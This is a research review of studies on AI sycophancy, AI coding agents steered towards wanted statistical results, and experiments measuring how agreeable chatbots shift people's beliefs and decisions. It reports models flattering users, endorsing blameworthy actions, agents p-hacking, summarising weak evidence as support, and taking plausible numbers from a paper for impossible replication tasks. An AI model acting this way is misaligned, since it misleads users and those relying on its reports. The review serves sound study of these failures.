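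The models scored between 0.59 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 0.84 (Gemini 3 Pro), which means the instruction reversed roughly a sixth of the answers it could have reversed in Claude and two-thirds in Gemini. When the prompt stated the user's belief but gave no instruction, the models scored between 0.47 and 0.57 on a similar scale, close to what a model would score if it ignored the user's opinion. Their answers still leaned slightly towards the user's view on four topics, including climate change and free speech.

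The factual topics show how a model can comply without saying anything false. The angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees on a flat surface, but some models justified answering "no" by bringing in spherical or hyperbolic geometry, where the sum is different. This point is true but almost never what a person asking about triangles needs, much like the interest-rate assumption in the analyst's brief.

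Studies of older models disagree about how much a user's bias affects the answer. Sun and Kok (2024), in *Investigating the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Prompts*, added a biased sentence to the end of two-choice questions, and accuracy fell in all four models they tested, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026), in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested eight models from around 2024 with earlier messages that were either neutral or biased. Six of the eight were slightly more biased after a biased message than after no message. But a neutral message usually raised bias even more, so the openly biased content, if anything, reduced it. Confirmation bias barely changed. A bias that a user states outright may therefore do less damage than one built into the question.

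### Evidence picked unasked

The clearest case of an assistant selecting evidence without being told to is the number-guessing experiment by Batista and Griffiths, where people did about as badly with an unmodified assistant as with one told to confirm every guess. Language models also favour confirming evidence when there is no user to please, so sycophancy may not fully explain this result.

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on a version of the same task in which they had to find the rule themselves. Each model saw three numbers, then had up to 45 turns in which to guess the rule and propose three more numbers to test. Most models mainly proposed numbers that fitted their own guesses, and the more a model did this, the less often it tended to find the rule.

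An assistant that treats the analyst's forecast as the hypothesis to test could make the same mistake. It would search for tram lines that fit the forecast, find some and report them in good faith. Training that eliminated flattery might not change this habit.

### Statistical analyses steered towards a wanted result

People now do much skilled work with AI agents, which write and run their own code. Suppose the analyst gives an agent ridership data from forty cities and asks whether new trams attract new passengers. The agent has to decide which cities to include, how to define a new passenger and what else to adjust for. Several sets of choices may be reasonable yet give different answers. Trying many sets and reporting the one that gives the desired result is called p-hacking, after the p-value that researchers use to judge statistical significance.

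In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran 4,946 analyses with four AI models and three datasets. One dataset concerned whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. The prompts ranged from one that called the hypothesis implausible to one that openly encouraged p-hacking. The share of analyses that declared the hypothesis supported differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between those two prompts, depending on the dataset. Calling the hypothesis plausible rather than implausible made only a modest difference.

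A separate AI auditor rejected 57% of the analyses written under the strongest encouragement, compared with 23% under neutral wording. The prompts still shifted the conclusions of the analyses that passed.

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had newer agents test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, using data that 73 human research teams had already analyzed to answer the same question. Each agent analyzed the data 20 times under each of three prompts. The first prompt was neutral. The second told the agent that it was a social scientist who believed the hypothesis. The third told it to try "alternative analytically defensible approaches" and select the results closest to the hypothesis.

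| Prompt | Claude Code (Opus 4.7): runs that declared support | Codex (GPT-5.5): runs that declared support |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| States a belief | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Asks for results that fit the hypothesis | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

Claude Code's numerical estimates hardly changed between the first prompt and the third, but the way it drew conclusions from them did. Under the neutral prompt, half of its conclusions cited a rule set in advance, such as requiring at least four of six effects to be negative and statistically significant. Under the third prompt, only two of the 20 did. Without a rule, it could describe mixed results as support. The tables still showed roughly the same weak evidence, so someone who read only the summary would have been badly misled.

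A stated belief had a much larger effect than this in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026). Miao and colleagues gave Claude Code, running on Sonnet 4.6, a one-paragraph belief and told it to analyse the data rigorously, without asking for a particular result. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models in ten rounds and chose one to report. On the same immigration question, agents with opposite beliefs reported opposite effects on average, and the gap between them was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. A gap also appeared after Miao and colleagues scrambled the data so that immigration had no real connection to attitudes.

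The agents' notes show how this happened. Two of them got nearly the same negative result from a simple analysis. The one assigned anti-immigration views took it as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. The one assigned pro-immigration views suspected that differences between countries were distorting the result and adjusted for them. The adjustment is reasonable, and so is omitting it in a first pass. But only the agent whose belief the result contradicted looked for a problem with it, much as Kahan's numerate partisans were thought to have done with the gun table.

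The two studies probably reached different results because they measured different things. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates in each run and compared believers with neutral agents. Miao and colleagues compared opposite believers on the single result each chose to report. That gap was close to zero in the first round, widened as the agents explored and widened again when they chose. An agent has more room to follow a belief when it can search for a long time and then freely choose which result to report. With only 20 runs per prompt, Alizadeh and colleagues could also have missed a moderate shift in verdicts.

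An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the 160 reports that Miao and colleagues collected, and 78% of a sample of 40 passed review by most of the human experts on their panel. Reports on both sides passed at similar rates. An analyst who already wanted one of these answers could get a competent report supporting it and show that report to a competent colleague without either of them finding anything wrong.

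### When the request is for criticism

Balani and Panda gave a model summaries of invented results and asked for a neutral report, an honest one, the strongest case that the findings mattered, or the most brutal criticism possible. They used another model to judge whether each report reached a wrong conclusion about the data. The table shows how often reports did so, with each figure based on 30 reports.

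| What the data showed | Neutral | Honest | Strongest case for | Brutal criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A real effect | 0% | 0% | 3% | 97% |
| An apparent effect with another cause | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Good evidence of no effect | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Too little data to tell | 3% | 13% | 100% | 70% |

Most of the reports behind the 100% figure did not claim an effect but presented the tiny sample as good evidence that there wasn't one, so the figure doesn't show assistants telling the user what she wanted to hear. The 97% figure is more worrying for anyone who hopes to correct one-sided support by asking for one-sided criticism. If the analyst's forecast had been right, asking for brutal criticism could have led her to abandon it.

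When the summary included a check showing that something else explained the apparent effect, no request led to a wrong conclusion, though asking for brutal criticism still changed the tone. A fact in the data was apparently harder to explain away than a matter of judgment. If the analyst's spreadsheet had shown how many of the forecast riders already took the bus, even a request for support might have done less harm.

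### What a stronger model changes

A more capable assistant can write a brief with sounder arguments and fewer mistakes for a colleague to catch. It can also find more of the user's errors. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, tested whether agents could recover published results from the original data and code. Claude Code got 93% of 221 tasks right and repaired any broken code it found. An agent that skilled would have a good chance of noticing the bus passengers if the analyst asked it to check her model.

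Ten of the tasks were impossible because data or code was missing. Both agents recognised all ten as impossible when they had only the files. The researchers then gave them the published paper and told them to look for results that matched it. Claude Code now recognised 70% of the impossible tasks and Codex 60%, and in the other cases they took plausible numbers from the paper. The instruction may not explain Claude Code's drop, since the paper alone had already cut its score to 63%. The paper alone had cut Codex's score only to 90%. The instruction also helped Codex finish many solvable tasks on which it had previously given up.

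More reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model more even-handed either. The instructions in *Confirming Our Biases?* worked about equally well at medium and high reasoning settings. In the rule-finding task, Jhaveri and colleagues found that the model Qwen3-32B solved 41% of the puzzles when it reasoned before answering and 33% when it didn't. But when it reasoned, a smaller share of its tests could have proved its guess wrong. Reasoning improved its answers without making it more likely to test for evidence against its own guess, which is close to what Perkins and Stanovich found in people.

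Cheap analysis can also expose a selective one. Miao and colleagues propose an "m-value", which measures how unusual a reported result is among all the reasonable analyses of the same data:

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result at or below the reported one) and (share at or above it)

A result has an m-value of 0.02 if only 1% of reasonable analyses give a result as high. Agents ran thousands of analyses of the immigration question, for about $100, and the human teams' results were then compared with theirs. If the teams had picked reasonable analyses at random, 5% of their results would have had an m-value below 0.05. In fact 13.5% did, as did 40% of the statistically significant results. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) similarly reruns the agent on parts of the data to see whether it tends to report an analysis when the result looks favourable. Agents do sometimes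 refuse to p-hack, but according to that paper their caution offers no statistical guarantee.

The wording of a request can determine whether an agent refuses it. Balani and Panda describe a study in which Asher and colleagues (2026) asked two coding agents to find significant results in data that contained little or no effect. The agents refused and called the request scientific misconduct. When the researchers presented the same search as a way of reporting uncertainty, the agents carried it out. A user needs some statistical training to think of using that wording or asking for "analytically defensible" alternatives. The tram analyst has that training and could use those words without suspecting that her request was improper.

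## What conversations with assistants do to beliefs and choices

A user can read a lopsided list without changing her mind, because she may allow for the slant or ignore the list. Only experiments on people can show how often that happens. Several teams have run them since 2025, and their results seem to conflict. In some, a few minutes with a chatbot left people more confident that they were right. In the experiment covering the widest range of decisions, people moved away from their first inclination.

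### Chatbots told to agree about politics

The closest test of entrenchment is *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025), which reports three experiments with 3,285 people on four divisive political topics. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first experiment. In it, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and their certainty about it, had a short chat with GPT-4o, and then gave both ratings again. Each person was randomly assigned to one of four chatbots. One had no special instructions, one had instructions to validate the person's view, and one had instructions to question it. The fourth talked about owning cats and dogs, which showed how much ratings drifted after a chat unrelated to guns.

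*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the validating chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and 4.04 points more certain. The questioning chatbot made them 2.28 points less extreme than the chat about pets did. The ordinary chatbot did not make attitudes significantly more extreme, although the researchers had predicted that it would. A second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* reports that the standard model had no effect on political attitudes there either.

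Shifts of two to four points are small, but they followed a single brief conversation. It is harder to say whether they count as entrenchment, because there is no correct level of support for gun control to compare them with, and a person may grow more certain for good reasons. But if the same instructions made both supporters and opponents more extreme, the chats can't have brought both groups closer to the truth.

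In the third experiment, Rathje and colleagues tested why agreeable chatbots change people's attitudes. They gave 1,183 people a chatbot that either agreed or disagreed with them, and that either offered facts or only expressed its agreement or disagreement. This time the chats ran on GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. People who talked to the agreeable chatbot ended up with more extreme attitudes than people who talked to the disagreeable one, but only when the chatbots offered facts. Validation made the chats more enjoyable but had little effect on attitudes.

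So if an assistant had told the tram analyst that her forecast was brilliant, she would probably have enjoyed the praise and believed much the same as before. The list of successful tram lines is what probably affected her beliefs. Participants also regarded the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. They treated selected facts as a fair sample, the same error that misleads the simulated users in Chandra and colleagues' study.

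### Advice about quarrels

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports that eleven models endorsed users' actions "49% more often" than humans did. That figure is almost certainly a difference in percentage points. On general requests for advice, human replies endorsed what the person had done or planned to do 39% of the time. A 49 percent increase would raise that to 58%, while a 49-point increase would raise it to 88%.

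The paper's figures support the second reading. For the advice questions, it labels each model's result with the difference from the 39% human rate, and the average difference is 48 percentage points. A second set of prompts came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had judged against the writer, so the human rate is 0% and a percentage increase can't be calculated. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. In a third set, made up of statements describing harmful or dishonest acts, the models endorsed 47%. The average of 48, 51 and 47 is 49, which is probably where the headline number came from. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article, reaches the same conclusion from a press report that Meta's Llama model scored 94%, or 55 points above the human average.

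When the models took an explicit side on the advice questions, they therefore endorsed about 87% of actions, more than twice the human rate. The typical model took a side in only 885 of its 3,027 replies. Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds* (2026) used "twice as likely", which describes the result better than "49% more often".

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas from the Reddit forum in which the forum had blamed the writer and GPT-4o had not. They then read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, participants recalled a real quarrel of their own and discussed it over eight rounds with a chatbot set up either to endorse their behaviour or to disapprove of it. The endorsing chatbot took the user's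 side about as often as leading commercial models do. The table gives the difference between people who got endorsement and people who got disapproval, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | People | Sense of being in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dilemma, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
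| Own quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Repairing the relationship meant apologising, taking the initiative to improve things or changing one's own behaviour. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement. Neither a warmer tone nor labelling the reply as coming from an AI changed the effect of endorsement on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. The effect was larger in people who thought their adviser was objective.

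These effects are much bigger than the ones on political attitudes, but they are differences between an assistant that endorsed the user and one that disapproved, and every participant got advice. In the live chats, the average rating was about 5.2 after endorsement and 4.2 after disapproval. If people would have rated themselves 5.2 with no chat, the whole difference came from the disapproving assistant lowering their ratings, whereas if they would have said 4.2, it all came from the endorsing assistant raising them. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies but dropped them because readers often took them as implicit approval.

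The experiments also don't clearly show people becoming entrenched in a mistaken belief they already held. In the imagined dilemmas, a crowd had judged the behaviour wrong, so extra conviction was probably a mistake, but the participants had no earlier position. Participants in the live chats surely had one, but nobody else knew what had happened, and some of them may have been in the right. The endorsing replies were clearly flawed in that they were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, much as the analyst's list left out the bus passengers.

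### Thirty decisions with an ordinary assistant

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, by John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann, who also worked on the study of debating tournaments, reports the result that most challenges the worry about assistants. In March 2026, they recruited 1,510 American adults and gave each person ten decisions from a set of thirty. They took the set from earlier research to avoid suspicion that they had chosen tasks to suit the result. Some tasks had a correct answer, such as working out a tax bill from a table of rates, while others depended on the participant's preferences, such as how much of $3 to give to a stranger.

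For each of the ten tasks, participants read the task, answered two comprehension questions, and said which way they were leaning. They were then randomly assigned either to decide immediately or to talk first with one of two assistants for about three minutes. One assistant was written to resemble an ordinary consumer chatbot. The other had the same instructions plus a line telling it to help participants feel confident in their leaning and their reasons. The chats ran on either GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. Each began with a prewritten message that described the task and stated the participant's leaning, and participants could edit this message before sending it. Every participant experienced all three conditions over the ten tasks.

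The ordinary assistant favoured the user's side. Conlon and Schwardmann listed 201 considerations relevant to the tasks and had another AI model mark which ones the assistant raised. On average, 62% of those it raised supported the user's leaning. With the extra instruction, the share rose to 77%.

To see what this did to decisions, they compared people who had started out leaning in opposite directions. Suppose that, without a chat, people inclined to be generous give the stranger $2.00 on average and people inclined to keep the money give $0.80. Polarization is the $1.20 between them. If the averages after a chat are $1.90 and $0.90, polarization has fallen to $1.00. The tasks used different units, so Conlon and Schwardmann divided every choice by the standard deviation of choices among people who had no chat, and then fitted this equation:

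choice = α + β₀ × up + β₁ × (chat × up) + β₂ × (chat × down) + error

Here "up" is 1 for people who leaned towards the higher option and 0 for everyone else, "down" is the reverse, and "chat" is 1 for people who talked to the assistant. The gap without a chat is β₀, and the chat changes it by β₁ − β₂. If assistants push people further in the direction they already leaned, β₁ − β₂ should be positive.

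Without a chat, people who leaned up and people who leaned down were 1.03 standard deviations apart. The ordinary assistant moved the first group down by 0.11 and the second up by 0.10, so the gap narrowed by 0.22, or about a fifth (p < 0.001). The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, though the narrowing met even a lenient standard of significance in only ten. Among the other five, only one showed a widening that came close to the usual standard (p = 0.054), a task about how much people would pay for two bags of coffee.

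The assistant with the extra instruction to build up the user's confidence left the gap about where it was. It narrowed the gap by an estimated 0.03, with a margin of error from a narrowing of about 0.10 to a widening of about 0.04. Sycophancy evidently had an effect, because it cancelled nearly all of the moderating effect of the ordinary assistant, but it did not leave people more polarized than having no assistant.

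Three of the thirty tasks offered only two options, so a person who wavered could only move towards the other side. When Conlon and Schwardmann used people's stated certainty about their choices in these tasks instead of the choices themselves, the average narrowing fell to 0.13. About a third of the headline effect therefore depends on how they scored these three tasks.

### Why people moved towards the middle

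Conlon and Schwardmann think people learned something from the assistant. Someone who leans towards a choice has usually overlooked a reason against it, and an assistant that gives three reasons for and two against may still supply the one they missed. On the tasks with correct answers, people who had talked to the ordinary assistant made errors 0.12 standard deviations smaller than people who had not (p < 0.05). They were also 0.14 standard deviations more certain of their answers, but this is not entrenchment, because their accuracy rose too.

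On tasks that depended on preferences, certainty rose by about the same amount, but there is no way to tell whether the increase was justified. The results for the more sycophantic assistant are more concerning because it raised certainty more than the ordinary one did and reduced errors less, though the difference in errors was not always statistically significant. Users feeling surer after worse advice is close to what the fourth premise predicts.

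Other explanations fit less well. The more flattering assistant moved people less towards the middle, which is the opposite of what we would expect if flattery had annoyed them into reconsidering. Accuracy improved, which would not have happened if the chats had only made choices more random. Extra time to think does not seem to be the reason either, because the narrowing was no larger in the tasks that people spent longest on. Across tasks, the share of supporting considerations predicted the effect of a chat better than the assistant's agreement did, and flattery predicted it worst. This agrees with the third experiment by Rathje and colleagues, in which facts moved attitudes and validation alone did not.

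Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields. About 85% correctly predicted that the assistant would be sycophantic, but 82% predicted that it would push people further apart. Only six predicted the actual result, which was that the ordinary assistant brought people together and sycophancy worked against this. The experts seem to have inferred the assistant's effect on people from its tone, as people also do in most public discussion of the subject.

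The researchers also sent the same opening messages, two for each task, to 54 other models from eight companies and counted the considerations in each first reply. All 54 models raised more reasons for the user's leaning than against it. About 65% were less sycophantic than the ordinary assistant in the experiment, which suggests that assistant was not unusually mild. All were less sycophantic than the version with the extra instruction. Among models released since 2024, sycophancy showed no significant trend. This comparison covers only first replies, though, and assistants give way more as a conversation goes on.

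### Ten minutes on public policy

Most of those thirty decisions were about matters on which people had no settled view. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans rated policy proposals on topics such as taxes, benefits, voting rules, energy and the regulation of chatbots, talked to one of six models, and then rated the proposals again. The models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three-quarters of the participants discussed the policies, for ten minutes on average, and the rest talked about travel.

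The researchers compared the effects of the conversations with the results of deliberative polls, in which randomly selected citizens read balanced briefings, discuss the issues in small groups and question experts who disagree. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab had run such polls on the same 65 proposals between 2019 and 2023. Conversations with the models tended to shift support for a proposal in the same direction as the deliberative poll had. The link was statistically significant for both the general political questions (p = 0.02) and the questions about AI (p = 0.01), but it did not appear among people who had talked about travel.

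Deliberation in the polls had brought the average Democrat and the average Republican 0.31 points closer together on a scale from 0 to 10, but conversations with the models did not reproduce this effect. After those conversations, the two were 0.03 points further apart, which is indistinguishable from no change (p = 0.71). The overall spread of opinion grew by about a tenth of a point, which was not significantly different from the change in the travel group (p = 0.07).

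Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy might explain the contrast, since a chatbot may challenge people less than a room that includes members of the other party would, but they did not test this. The polls also offered participants much more than a chat does, and they involved different people in different years. The experiment does show that ordinary assistants can change policy opinions in a broadly sensible direction while leaving the parties as far apart as before.

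### Political comments after ChatGPT

In all of these experiments, researchers introduced the chatbot. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) studied what happened when people could use one as they pleased. They analysed millions of comments posted in Reddit's largest political forum before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They placed each comment on a scale from liberal to conservative by comparing its words and phrases with those that each party used in congressional speeches in 2021.

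After the release, liberal users wrote more liberal comments and conservative users wrote more conservative ones. The average change was large enough to move a user from the middle of their own side into its most extreme 30%. The comments also became less hostile, even those that showed no sign of AI help. The researchers concluded that neither the 2022 midterm elections nor a general drift across Reddit was likely to explain the change in political slant.

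To look for a mechanism, they also estimated which comments ChatGPT had helped to write. Nobody can be certain of this, so they relied on features such as length and the predictability of the wording. Comments that looked AI-assisted tended to echo the post they answered. With such help, liberals sounded more liberal than usual when replying to a liberal post and less liberal than usual when replying to a conservative one. The first effect was much stronger, and overall polarization rose, mainly among people who seldom commented. Their comments also showed the strongest signs of AI assistance.

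This is the only study here that covers ordinary use over a long period, but it is weak evidence about belief. It measures what people posted, and somebody who pastes in a fluent paragraph may believe it no more firmly than the clumsy one she would have written herself. The measure could also mislead because ChatGPT's prose is closer to a congressional speech than most Reddit comments are. A user whose opinions had not changed might score as more partisan because her comments now contained more of her party's stock phrases. The assistant that Wang and colleagues describe was also agreeing with the post on the screen, which may not be the user's own view.

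### Reconciling the results

Once the assistants and the comparison groups stand side by side, the experiments conflict less than their titles do.

| Subject | Assistant | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political attitudes | Ordinary | Chat about pets | No significant change in extremity |
| Political attitudes | Told to validate | Chat about pets | More extreme and more certain |
| Quarrels | Set up to endorse | Assistant that disapproved | Surer of being right, less willing to make amends |
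| Thirty decisions | Ordinary | No chat | Opposed groups moved closer |
| Thirty decisions | Told to build confidence | No chat | No significant change |
| Policy proposals | Ordinary | Chat about travel | Shifts in opinion, no narrowing between parties |

Making an assistant more agreeable pushed people towards their starting position in every experiment that tested this, whether on politics, quarrels or the thirty decisions. An ordinary assistant moderated people's choices in the thirty decisions but had no significant effect on political attitudes. None of the experiments that compared an ordinary assistant with an unrelated chat, or with no chat, found that it reliably made people more polarized.

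An experiment can show that assistants amplify motivated reasoning only if it compares using an assistant with what people would do otherwise. The experiments on quarrels found that the kind of advice people get makes a large difference, but they didn't test whether people would have been better off with no advice. The rule-finding experiment by Batista and Griffiths has the same gap. None of the experiments compared an assistant with the columnists and slanted web searches that people could turn to for support instead.

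How firmly people held their views probably explains much of the remaining difference. Participants in the thirty tasks had formed their leanings a minute earlier, on questions like how many tables of digits to count for pay, so any new consideration could change them. Most people with a view on gun control have already heard the main arguments. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may have a larger effect on questions tied to someone's identity or self-regard. However, deliberation brought the parties closer on the same proposals that the chatbots discussed, so political views can change.

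The effect of disagreement on strong views also varies. The questioning chatbot made people's attitudes less extreme, and in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), an opposing chatbot shifted opinions more than two other kinds did. But *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), with 336 participants, reports signs that people with extreme views may hold them more firmly when a chatbot disagrees. That observation came from reading the conversations and needs a proper test.

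The studies also measured different things. Conlon and Schwardmann's main result is about choices, whereas entrenchment is about belief. Someone who meant to give the stranger $2.20 and gives $1.80 after a chat has moved towards the middle, but she may be as sure as before that generosity was right. Conlon and Schwardmann also asked how confident people were that the best decision lay on the side they had first favoured. On that measure the opposed groups moved only 0.05 standard deviations closer, which could easily be chance (p = 0.18). Their evidence that ordinary assistants moderate people's choices is therefore much stronger than their evidence that assistants moderate beliefs.

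The direction in which assistants shift opinions may also depend on the user. According to Semafor, the data editor of the *Financial Times* has argued that chatbots draw people towards mainstream and expert opinion. That would fit the gain in accuracy on the objective tasks and the resemblance to the deliberative polls. If this is right, an ordinary assistant would moderate most people whose views are far from the consensus, but would do little to correct someone whose error the experts share.

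Almost all of this evidence comes from single conversations that lasted a few minutes. Conlon and Schwardmann saw no change in the effect over ten tasks, but the tasks took only about an hour in total. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues ran five studies with 3,075 participants in total, including one that lasted three weeks (*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*). They found that sycophantic AI changed how people approached their closest relationships. This gives some reason to expect effects that a short conversation would not reveal, though relationships are very different from forecasts.

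### When the user asks for her own side

None of these experiments isolates the effect of the tram analyst's request for the best arguments that she was right. In the thirty tasks, the opening message stated a leaning and left the assistant to respond. Participants could then ask for supporting arguments, but the researchers did not vary whether they did. In the experiments on politics and quarrels, the researchers decided how one-sided the assistant would be. Some Reddit users presumably did ask ChatGPT to argue their side, but Wang and colleagues could see only the resulting comments.

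The closest substitutes are the chatbots instructed to support the user, because asking an ordinary assistant for a one-sided brief makes it behave similarly. If the analyst had only a slight leaning on a task that was new to her, such an assistant would probably leave her about where she started. If she already held a firm view, it might make her a few points more certain. Her forecast is closer to the second case because she made it herself, she has to defend it on Monday, and her colleagues will remember if it was wrong.

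She is better protected than the people in those experiments in one respect, because she knows that she asked for one side. An experiment on her case would first have to measure what people believe about a question with a known answer. It would then randomly assign them to ask an assistant for their own side, ask it neutrally, or search without one, and measure their confidence and accuracy afterwards. It would also have to test whether someone like her discounts the arguments in the brief because she chose the side, or remembers on Monday only that there were many of them.

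The debaters' beliefs shifted even though they knew their side was assigned at random, which gives some reason to expect the second.

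## Are able users affected more or less than others?

The tram analyst can follow every argument in her brief, tell which ones would survive a hostile question, and ask for better versions of the rest. A colleague who is bad with numbers could get the same brief just as quickly. It is not obvious which of them would end up more entrenched, because two reasonable hypotheses give opposite answers and we can't tell which is right from the average effects in the chat experiments.

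### Levelling or steering

The levelling hypothesis is that an assistant gives everyone the skill to justify what they want to believe, so assistants most affect the people who had the least of that skill before. The steering hypothesis is that getting good arguments out of an assistant and defending them later takes skill, so assistants affect able users most.

An invented example shows how the predictions differ. Suppose people with a mistaken forecast are 60% sure of it with no reasons for it, and 4 percentage points surer for each reason they have. Working alone, a low scorer thinks of one reason and a high scorer thinks of four, so they are 64% and 76% sure. If levelling is right, the assistant brings both up to five reasons, which is as many as anyone wants, and both become 80% sure. If steering is right, a reason counts only when the user could defend it to a colleague. The low scorer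 then ends up with two such reasons and is 68% sure, while the high scorer ends up with seven and is 88% sure.

| Hypothesis | Group | Reasons, alone and with assistant | Confidence, alone and with assistant | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levelling | Low scorers | 1, then 5 | 64%, then 80% | +16 |
| Levelling | High scorers | 4, then 5 | 76%, then 80% | +4 |
| Steering | Low scorers | 1, then 2 | 64%, then 68% | +4 |
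| Steering | High scorers | 4, then 7 | 76%, then 88% | +12 |

The high scorers' change is 12 points lower than the low scorers' under levelling and 8 points higher under steering. Only steering produces the greater amplification in high scorers that would make assistants especially dangerous to intelligent people.

Most studies of numeracy and myside bias found that able people working alone were about as biased as everyone else. This is a problem for the levelling hypothesis, because in the example high scorers are surer of their mistakes before they open a chat, since they can already justify them. Perhaps a shortage of arguments does not usually limit people's bias, in which case giving less able people more arguments may not change them as much as the hypothesis predicts.

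Steering depends on able people using their skill to defend the forecast, when they could instead use it to check what the assistant wrote. It does not depend on how biased they are when they work alone.

### Reasoning puzzles with a faulty assistant

The best evidence on ability comes from experiments on whether people check an AI's answers. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people seven puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem, each with a tempting wrong answer. Most participants had a GPT-4o chat window beside the puzzles, which they could use or ignore. Hidden instructions made GPT-4o give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation.

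In the first of three experiments, people without an assistant solved 46% of the puzzles. People with one solved 71% when it had the correct answer and 32% when it had the wrong one. These figures include the nearly half of puzzles on which they never opened the chat. When they asked and got a wrong answer, they adopted it 80% of the time. Access to the assistant also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong.

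People with higher fluid intelligence did better against the faulty assistant. Someone who scored one standard deviation higher than another person on a two-minute test of fluid intelligence had about twice the odds of solving a puzzle when the assistant's answer was wrong. Among people who asked for help, the higher scorer's odds of adopting a wrong answer were about a quarter of the other person's.

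Need for cognition, or how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, seemed to protect people in a different way. Questionnaires measure it with statements such as "Learning new ways to think doesn't excite me very much", which appears in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who scored high on this trait also solved more puzzles when the assistant was wrong, but mainly because they asked it less often. When they did ask, they were not reliably better than others at rejecting a wrong answer (p = 0.41).

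The second experiment, in which some people had only 30 seconds per puzzle, found no link between either trait and how often people followed the assistant. This is weaker counter-evidence than it sounds because the analysis seems to have counted good and bad advice together, so someone who accepts good advice and rejects bad advice would not stand out.

When Shaw and Nave pooled all three experiments, the odds of solving a puzzle were 16 times higher with a correct assistant than with a faulty one. Each additional standard deviation of fluid intelligence multiplied that ratio by 0.69. The ratio would be about 23 for users one standard deviation below average and 11 for users one above, and still nearly 8 for users two above. Trust in AI mattered much more than intelligence, since each additional standard deviation of trust multiplied the ratio by 2.8.

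So intelligence helps, but a bright person who trusts the assistant could easily do worse than a less intelligent sceptic.

The pooled result compares faulty advice with correct advice, not with having no assistant, so it also doesn't show that faulty advice does less damage to able people. Suppose an able person would solve 80% of the puzzles alone and 50% with a faulty assistant, while a less able person would go from 20% to 10%. The able person is still far more accurate, but her score drops by 30 points, compared with 10 for the less able person. His score drops less because the faulty assistant usually gives him a wrong answer he would have given anyway.

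The larger difficulty in applying this to motivated reasoning is that participants had no reason to prefer one answer to another, such as whether a ball costs 5 cents or 10. They had no reputation or forecast to protect, so they could use whatever skill they had to check the answers. Incentives and feedback made a large difference in the third experiment. Shaw and Nave paid some people 20 cents for each correct answer, with a chance at a $20 prize, and told them after every puzzle whether they had been right. These people rejected 42% of the wrong answers they received, compared with 20% among people who got neither money nor feedback, so some of the people who accepted wrong answers could evidently have caught them. The analyst has the opposite incentive until Monday, and nobody will tell her after each argument whether it was sound.

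Anyone who doubts a wrong answer to one of these puzzles can also check it. Fluid intelligence probably helps people notice such errors, but the only problem with the analyst's list was an omission.

### Subgroups in the advice experiments

Participants in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* had slight leanings, and the paper tests whether the ordinary assistant affected some people differently from others. The table gives the change, in standard deviations, in the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions. A negative number means the chat brought them closer.

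| People or tasks compared | Change in the gap | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI at least weekly / less often | −0.26 / −0.10 | 0.02 |
| Made a comprehension error / made none | −0.36 / −0.19 | 0.14 |
| Use AI for work / do not | −0.27 / −0.16 | 0.16 |
| Use AI for personal advice / do not | −0.23 / −0.18 | 0.41 |
| Name sycophancy as a drawback of AI / do not | −0.22 / −0.21 | 0.89 |

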